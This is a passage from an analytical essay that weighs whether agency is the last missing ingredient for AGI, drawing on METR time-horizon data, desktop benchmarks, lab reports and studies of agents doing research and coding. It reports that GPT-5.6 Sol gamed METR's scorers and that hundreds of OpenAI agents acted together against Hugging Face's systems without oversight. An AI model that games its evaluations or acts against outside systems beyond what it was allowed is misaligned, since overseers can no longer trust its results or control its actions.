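| Other | 1 | 1 |
| All failed runs examined | 31 | 32 |

Planning, persistence and correction are all parts of agency, and together they account for 24 of each model's failures. This is the best support in METR's data for step 2. METR similarly wrote that spring in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps.

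The table fits step 3 less well. Repeating failed actions nearly disappeared from one model to the next, while giving up too early became twice as common. If agency were a single component, its parts would presumably have improved together. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it succeeded at more of the easy ones, which may be the only reason giving up increased. But the drop in repeated actions is large, and it happened without fixing the other parts of agency. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools.

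Both models are now old, and the table records failures from 2023 and 2024. An agent that works through a twelve-hour task must have largely stopped repeating itself.

### Three horizons for one model

By the spring of 2026, METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the best agents. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The enlarged set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of these, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

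In June, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed because of how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. The horizon is shorter if those runs count as failures and longer if they count as successes. Cheating means getting the scoring program to register a success without doing the task as intended. METR looks for it with automatic searches, and then several people review the suspicious runs.

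The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule makes a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days. The effect is so large because an agent near the top of the scale has succeeded at almost all the shorter tasks, which leaves a handful of long tasks to determine where its curve crosses 50 per cent. A few changed scores can move that crossing far beyond the longest task in the set. METR itself didn't regard the figures as robust.

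Cheating should count as failure when measuring how much useful work the model can do, which gives 11.3 hours, a little less than for Claude Opus 4.6. It's harder to say what the cheating means for agency. An agent that discovers how the scorer works and finds a way around it has explored, planned and acted towards a goal, so it doesn't lack agency in Ladish's sense, even though it pursued the wrong goal.

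### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The instructions are complete, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, nobody else is involved, and a program can check the result. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's day of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, a reading METR rejects.

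One reason is that the people METR timed were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the staff's times predicted. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the project well.

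Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the task or resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, particularly when they had to look for information or got no clear feedback. But their results improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half. This suggests that messiness delays agents' success rather than preventing it, at least at the modest levels in these tasks. Whether this holds for work in companies is disputed. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' time horizons on real research work are far shorter and growing far more slowly.

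*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest evaluations of public models. The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but agents remain weaker where the work takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

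The second of these results is a problem for step 2, because scoring an argument takes hardly any planning. A model that scores arguments badly isn't losing track of a long plan, so a better scaffold or more persistence wouldn't obviously help. Newsroom America explains the weakness differently, saying that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics because a program can check the answers, and that it is harder to apply where nobody can quickly say what counts as success.

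### Office work on a simulated desktop

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were very different. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Long tasks are common in ordinary office work, where an agent has to operate the same programs as a person.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test released in June, has 108 professional tasks on a simulated desktop computer. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Most tasks require the agent to carry information between two or more programs or websites. Agents need more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version of OSWorld. If an agent got each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrected its mistakes, it would finish 74 per cent of 30-step tasks and 8 per cent of 250-step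 ones.

The original OSWorld scored each task as a success or a failure, while the new version also awards partial credit. *LongHorizon-Harness* therefore reports both binary accuracy, the share of tasks with a full score, and partial accuracy, the average score over all 108 tasks.

Partial and binary accuracy can differ greatly. If every task has ten equally weighted parts and an agent gets each part right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, its partial accuracy is 90 per cent and its binary accuracy is 35 per cent. Another agent might do 35 per cent of the tasks perfectly and achieve nothing on the rest, so that both of its figures are 35 per cent. The first agent fits the pattern that step 2 predicts, because it can do nearly all the parts but seldom the whole task, whereas the second can't do most of the tasks. Binary accuracy is the right figure to compare with METR's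 horizons, which also count only finished work, and it is the one that matters to an employer who needs the whole job done. Comparing one agent's partial accuracy with another's binary accuracy doesn't show which agent is more capable.

OSWorld 2.0 is a less direct test of agency than METR's tasks because an agent that works by clicking can also fail by misreading the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* partly avoids this problem by letting the agent type commands and run programs as well as use the mouse, whereas most of the official results come from agents that only operate the screen. A higher score with that harness could therefore reflect less need to read the screen rather than better planning. *LongHorizon-Harness* also used the same language model, qwen3.7-plus, to act as the agent, to play the user who answers the agent's questions, and to help run the official evaluation. This could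 inflate the agent's score if the evaluator overlooks the same mistakes as the agent.

### One missing component or many gains

Agents' time horizons doubled between seven and eight times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, over a series of models from competing companies. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models have no agency until a breakthrough supplies it. If agents had been missing a single undiscovered component of agency, their horizons should have stayed near the length of a single step. In the range that METR can measure, successive models have closed most of the gap that Ladish described in 2023.

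However, the smooth curve is weaker evidence against a single advance than it looks. A horizon averages over more than a hundred tasks, so a new method that suddenly solved a tenth of them would appear as one more step up the curve. Companies also apply new methods gradually, with more training in each model. One advance could therefore make the curve steeper without a visible jump, and the curve did become steeper around 2024. Horizons that double every 89 days grow about seventeenfold in a year, which would count as sudden in most fields.

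Boddy and Joseph's objection to mixed measurements also applies to time horizons. An agent's horizon grows if the agent plans better, but also if it knows more about programming or makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. GPT-5 tended to either succeed consistently or fail consistently at a given task, which suggests that particular skills account for a good part of the growth.

The November results are compatible with a defender of the four steps holding that agents still lack something needed for tasks METR couldn't include until recently, such as deciding which research question is worth a month's work. But lacking a sense of what is worth doing is different from lacking the ability to plan, act and correct mistakes, so the defender would need a separate argument that one algorithmic advance could supply that sense.

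The series also weakens the four-step argument's assumption that fast progress would come as a surprise. If horizons keep doubling, agents could reach month-long software tasks within a year or two of early 2026 without any single breakthrough. "Within years" could therefore be true even if "one algorithmic advance" is false. People would then see the ability approaching in the measurements, as long as someone can still build tasks long enough to measure it.

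## Agents observed in real work

Most jobs, unlike METR's tasks, require someone to decide what is worth doing, and it may take months to learn whether the result is any good. The companies that build agents now use them for much of their own research and publish figures about it. These figures are hard to check because outsiders can't see the work, and the companies that publish them also sell the agents. Outside researchers have also studied agents doing real research and software work.

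### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. A generous rater would inflate both figures, so the growth is more believable than the level, as long as Anthropic rated both months in the same way. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* argues for publishing internal figures because public benchmarks measure what models can do but can't show how much the models speed up AI development.

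Anthropic's estimates of that speed-up differ widely. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the pace had doubled.

Both estimates could be right. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Under Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster. If coding is half the work, making it ten times faster makes the whole only 1.8 times faster, and even making it instant would only double the overall speed.

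The staff may also have overestimated how much AI helped them. Quartz (2026) describes a METR trial of early-2025 tools in which programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when they had taken 19 per cent longer. METR later found some evidence of a speed-up with newer tools but considered it unreliable.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself. However, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called the same weekend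 for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, which suggests that the company's motives weren't purely promotional.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth of model time a day, at the prices customers pay. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as time spent on a successful one.

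OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

Ramez Naam thinks the success rates in OpenAI's data on real research tasks are roughly flat. Flat rates wouldn't prove that the agents had stopped improving, because researchers may give better agents harder tasks of the same length. However, the published rates may be too high for research as a whole, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and open-ended research is probably over-represented among these.

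### Two unpublished research questions

Outside researchers have tested agents on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

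Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting processors, and web access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. The only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most respondents expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

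The authors nevertheless gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections. They had four main objections:

- The data were too narrow. The agents relied on small sets of hand-picked examples or on artificial changes to real data, and didn't justify their choices.
- The conclusions didn't follow from the experiments. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".
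- The papers contributed little that was new, although the one on personas included a minor result that interested its reviewer.
- The writing was so dense and full of qualifications that the reviewers had trouble working out what the agents had done.

The agents had started well. Both authors said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, each after a small experiment, and spent most of the remaining time documenting that nothing had worked. (Kirgis and colleagues had required a paper and given the agents no option to report failure, which may have encouraged this.)

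The agents could get criticism by sending drafts to another AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

This is some of the best evidence for step 2. The agents didn't start again, even though they had the technical skill, a warning that the plan was failing, and enough time and money. But they also chose bad data and misjudged what makes a paper worth publishing, and better planning wouldn't necessarily prevent those failures of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the agents failed to change course because they lacked creativity or because they had locked themselves into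 a belief.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the core team are also known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. The team published the reviews and many of the records so that others could check its interpretation.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original scaffold caused them. This agent did find a suitable real-world dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. Neither experiment included GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so the results may already be out of date.

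### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Agents do much better when the goal is clear and the work is easy to check. Bun is a widely used tool for running and testing JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, he ran about 64 copies of Claude in parallel for 11 days. They wrote over a million lines of code at a cost of roughly $165,000. Sumner thought a human team would have needed about a year.

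Sumner has an interest in the result. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a Claude model before its release. His estimate for a human team is also a guess, since no team tried the rewrite. But the new program works. Sumner said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had been using the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked this on his own computer and was convinced, because his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun that wasn't yet on the list of public releases.

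The port required agents to do a huge amount of connected work and keep it working together, which the agents Ladish described in 2023 could not have done. But the 64 agents could work at once only because much of the port split into independent pieces. METR wouldn't count those pieces as one long task, so the port doesn't show that Claude has a time horizon of a year. The old program also determined in detail what the new one had to do. Sumner had chosen the project, and he could tell whether it had succeeded by comparing the two versions.

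### More code and few more releases

The Bun port was one unusual project by an expert with early access to a model. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary programmers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

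By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of this growth could have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12 per cent came as soon as people adopted the tools, and the rest built up as they used them more.

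The size of the gain is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, found average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They regard their own results as closer to an upper limit than an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. Even at this company, the gain was small and uncertain in code projects begun before 2022.

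Human reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. Slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair, wouldn't show up in that figure.

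Pull requests are still only a step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier. The gains shrank at each stage from writing code to publishing a finished version:

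| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which finished software needs both code and human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights, output is

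Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent, because people can't review and release software any faster.

The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them.

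Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells an AI coding tool, provided some of the data. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research version, the paper by Demirer and colleagues hasn't been peer-reviewed, and at least one of them has disclosed relevant outside relationships. But an interest in selling coding tools is unlikely to explain the disappointing figure for releases. Timing is a bigger concern, because agents that work on their own became widely available only in mid-2025, and code written in the spring may not ship until the autumn. The study also excludes most software that companies write for internal use.

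These results are weaker evidence about the agents' own limits than they appear to be. Releases can lag because people insist on checking the code, even if an agent could have done it well enough. When the company that He and colleagues studied handed more of its code review to software, the rate of reversed changes stayed flat. If that continues to work, some of the delay from human review could disappear without any advance in agency.

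### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents pursued a goal together against the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, while it tightened its controls and monitoring.

This is strong evidence of agency outside a test. The agents kept working towards a goal in an environment nobody had simplified for them, and they coordinated with one another. They would score high on acting without human oversight and persisting towards a goal, two of Boddy and Joseph's dimensions. Nobody wanted this agency, so a shortage of agency can't be the only reason agents don't do what people hope.

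The incident is much weaker evidence of general ability. It took place in computing, where language models are strongest, and success at one kind of task there doesn't imply good judgement in research or business. A success is also more likely when many agents try. If 500 agents each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99 per cent.

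The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, abandoned their most ambitious ideas within hours. One possible explanation for the difference is that an agent working on a computer system usually finds out at once whether an action worked, while a researcher whose experiment fails has to judge whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was bad. If so, agents already have considerable agency where feedback is quick and clear, but lose much of it where they have to judge the results themselves.

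### What remains with people

Agents do worse in real work than their test results would predict. If more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks at OpenAI needed help, agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. METR's most cautious estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent horizon was about 11 hours, which implies a success rate above half on tasks of that length. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure covers six months and includes older models, and researchers may sometimes have stepped in when the agent would have managed without them. But it is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks.

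People at the laboratories still choose the problems. OpenAI reports that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' text. Share of text is a poor measure of planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and the project's code may take thousands of lines. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps growing while people keep control of the direction.

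A company may also have people make such decisions for safety or responsibility, which doesn't prove that agents couldn't make them. The rejected papers are better evidence, because the agents were free to make their own decisions and made bad ones. People also still run long projects. The Bun project took 11 days and Sumner was in charge, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported an agent that picked a research question, worked on it for months and produced a result that experts accepted.

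Whether this supports step 2 depends on how broadly agency is defined. If agency includes knowing which problems matter and when a result is good enough, then it is most of what agents lack at work. If it means only planning, acting and correcting mistakes, step 2 explains why the research agents didn't start again, but not why they thought a handful of hand-picked examples was enough.

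## Ability profiles and whether agency is the only thing missing

Step 2 would be easy to check if we had a complete list of the abilities a general intelligence needs, with a score for each. If agency were the only low score, step 2 would be right. Several researchers have drawn up lists of these abilities, but the only one with scores doesn't include agency.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

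*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which rests on about a century of test results. Psychologists gave many tests to many people, looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well, and treated each group as evidence of one broad ability.

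Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities that don't require a body and gave each 10 points out of 100. Each ability divides into smaller ones with their own tests:

- Arithmetic is worth 2 points, and a model can earn both by solving more than 95 per cent of a set of word problems.
- Writing is worth 3, which a model earns with 4 out of 6 on essays from an American graduate entrance exam.
- Social science is worth 2, for proficiency in any two of five subjects.
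- Induction, or working out a rule from examples, is worth 4. The score depends on how the model ranks against people on puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern.

Passing a public test isn't enough, because a company may have trained its model on the questions. The examiner should also try reworded versions. Anyone can mark the answers by hand, but two examiners may disagree.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 lacked |
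|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Official scores for 2026 models don't seem to exist. In August 2026, the definition's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still gave only these two columns. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, also still relied on the original table. The profile therefore describes the leading models of 2025.

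Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can also mislead, because a model that scored 90 with 0 for memory storage could still be badly impaired, like a person with amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as powerful as its weakest part. If that is right, the lowest of the ten scores, which is 0 for GPT-5, would be a better summary than the total.

### What happened to agency

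Planning is the ability in the table closest to agency, and it is worth 1 point out of 100, as part of on-the-spot reasoning. The sample question asks for a 14-day trip through three cities, given which pairs of cities have direct flights. Adaptation is worth another point. The examiner tests it with a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule after being told only whether each move was right. GPT-5 got the point for planning but not the one for adaptation, so full marks on both would have raised its total from 57 to 58.

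The definition hardly measures agency in Ladish's sense, so the fact that 42 of the 43 missing points lie outside planning is weaker evidence against step 2 than it appears. The planning question only tests whether a model can write a plan down, not whether it can follow the plan for two weeks and repair it when an airline cancels a flight. METR estimates that GPT-5's time horizon is about sixty times GPT-4's, yet all of that progress in carrying out long tasks corresponds to a single point for planning here.

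The omission goes back to the theory of human intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists the sixteen broad abilities in the version by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors. They include smell and reaction time, but not agency. The statistical method behind the theory can find only abilities that the tests measure and on which people differ, and a test taken in one sitting can't show whether someone would finish a year-long project.

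Agency may simply be what a mind has once its reasoning, memory and perception are good enough. A model with 100 points would then have it without a separate algorithmic advance. Agency may instead be an ability of its own, in which case a model could score 100 and still be unable to run a company. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this second possibility. They distinguish AGI from "self-sustaining AI", which could operate indefinitely and acquire its own resources, and they think self-sustaining AI could arrive before or after AGI.

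The strong version of step 2 fails under either possibility. Even if agency deserved a large score of its own, GPT-5 would still have had poor vision and no lasting memory.

### Two lists that make room for agency

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a rival list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). One is "executive functions", the abilities behind goal-directed behaviour, including planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking. Another, metacognition, includes monitoring one's own thinking, which an agent needs to notice its mistakes. Agency in the sense of the four steps therefore spans at least two of the ten faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a point or two in a hundred.

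To improve comparisons with people, Burnell and colleagues also propose giving a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same tests as the system, under the same conditions. They would then report what share of these adults the system beats on each faculty. So far, their profiles describe hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can yet use their list of ten faculties to check whether executive functions are the weakest.

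Only one of the lists has agency as an entry of its own. Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, has a table of fifteen capabilities in which the AI systems of mid-2024 fell short of human experts. For each, Aguirre guessed how likely it was that human-level performance would come from more scaling, from adding known techniques, or from new ones:

| Capability | Scaling | Known techniques | New techniques |
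|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| World models | 20% | 50% | 30% |

These are one person's rough guesses (the row for reasoning adds up to 105 per cent), but they cast doubt on the four-step argument. Like the argument's defenders, Aguirre expects broadly superhuman AI soon, but he thinks agency is one of the items least likely to need a new method. He considers learning and memory three times as likely to need one, and world models, the internal pictures of how things behave that people use to predict what will happen next, six times as likely.

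### Which gaps look hardest to close

Adam Khoja, another of Hendrycks's co-authors, examined what it would take to gain each of the missing points. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort advances into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" work is incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is about as big as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as transformers trained on huge amounts of text did.

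They think business-as-usual work will probably deal with reasoning, hearing, speed, working memory and made-up facts. They consider visual processing and continual learning (learning that continues after training ends) the two hardest gaps.

Khoja and Hiscott still expect routine work to be enough for vision, and part of their evidence is good. On a subset of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5, released fifteen months later, scored 70.8. People average 88.9. They also suspect that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of vision, because leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a pattern-puzzle IQ test when they got the puzzles as text. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models were barely above chance. Khoja and Hiscott are optimistic there because general progress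 tends to improve every ability, which is a weak argument.

They think continual learning is the only item that needs a breakthrough, and they guess that a standard breakthrough will be enough. A model's weights are frozen once training ends, so it keeps nothing it learns during a session unless somebody feeds notes back to it. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A model would need lasting memory to score that high, because the other nine abilities add up to only 90.

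This forecast has nearly the same form as steps 3 and 4. One advance arrives within years, adds to a large stock of existing skills, and produces AGI. But Khoja and Hiscott think the missing piece is continual learning rather than agency, and they also expect AGI to require a good deal of ordinary engineering. Someone could accept that the last step will be sudden and still reject step 2.

### Brilliant at mathematics and bad at counting

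The profile has become more uneven since GPT-5. Tier 4 is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and is meant to challenge professional mathematicians. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, according to the news outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Yet the same model, given three tries at each question, solved only 27.5 per cent of the picture-counting questions that Su and colleagues had checked were easy for people.

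Even allowing for how Su and colleagues selected their questions, it would be very surprising to meet a mathematician who could solve nearly all of Tier 4 but usually miscounted the rings in a crowded picture.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that abilities which go together in people may not do so in AI systems, and they weighted all ten abilities equally because they didn't know which matter most in a machine. The two GPT-6 Astra results suggest they were right to be careful. The results also undermine the argument for step 4 that a model that gains agency will become good at everything because a person with the same talents would be. A huge improvement in mathematics didn't bring counting up to the level of an ordinary adult, and there is no obvious reason why a huge improvement in planning would.

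### Four gaps that sceptics name

People who doubt that bigger versions of today's models will become AGI often cite continual learning, data efficiency, hierarchical planning and reliability as unsolved problems. A defender of step 2 could argue that some of these are part of agency, so it matters how each relates to planning, acting and correcting mistakes.

**Continual learning** is necessary for agency on long projects. For a few hours, an agent can manage without it by keeping everything in its context, the text the model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", which means using a strength to make up for a weakness. They argue that it fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated experience, because long contexts take a lot of computation and the model loses track of what matters in them.

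*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests continual learning directly, with professional assignments written by more than fifty experts. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. Later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks.

Those figures don't establish that the agent failed to learn, although it looks that way. Suppose an agent had a 75 per cent chance of passing any level it reached. It would finish all five levels 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵) and clear 46 per cent of levels on average, because failing one level also keeps it from reaching the later ones. That is very close to the real result, so the agent may have failed at a steady rate. If the later levels are harder for a newcomer, a steady rate could even mean that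 it was learning.

Another result from the exam is more useful for step 2. When agents were told what had gone wrong and given one chance to revise, the median gain was only 5.3 percentage points. Correcting a mistake after someone points it out is part of agency by any definition, and these agents were poor at it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer to isolating learning. An agent works through a series of machine-learning research tasks, and the experimenters measure the effect of what it kept from earlier tasks on where it starts, what it tries and how well it finishes.

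**Data efficiency**, or learning from few examples, is separate from agency during training. Language models need far more text than a child does, but that is not evidence about how well they plan. In use, however, data efficiency becomes a precondition for agency, because a new job offers few examples and no chance to practise a million times. The best 2026 result is encouraging. GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many actions as the human baseline, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. So a network that took an enormous amount of text to train can still learn a small new environment quickly, at least for as long as it keeps its notes.

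**Hierarchical planning** means breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones still. Someone organising a conference, for example, has to book a hall, and to do that they first have to settle the date. This kind of planning is part of agency. If it were the main obstacle, agents should fail mostly because they plan badly.

In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of specialist tasks in fields from law to agriculture, about three quarters of the failures by Claude Code running Opus 4.7 were errors of understanding or approach. The paper attributes most of the trouble to missing knowledge of the field rather than poor execution, since agents that didn't know the right specialist software improvised scripts instead.

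That interpretation is plausible, but it understates planning errors. Choosing a bad approach is also a planning error, and an agent with more agency might have looked up how specialists do the job before starting. The differences between fields support the paper's view a little better. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored roughly 55 to 85 per cent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25 per cent in education. A general inability to plan should have lowered their scores in every field, unless the education tasks needed longer plans.

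**Reliability** depends on many abilities, so it can't be one missing part. Agents become more reliable when they catch their own errors, which is agency, but also when they stop making things up. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions on a test of obscure facts, and even a perfect planner will carry out a bad plan if it starts from an invented fact. In 2026, OpenAI found that a person had stepped in during more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Its data don't show how many of those interventions corrected a plan and how many corrected a fact.

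Of the four, only hierarchical planning is entirely a matter of agency. Even if a new method solved it completely, agents would still forget what they learned last month.

### Does agency need an understanding of other people?

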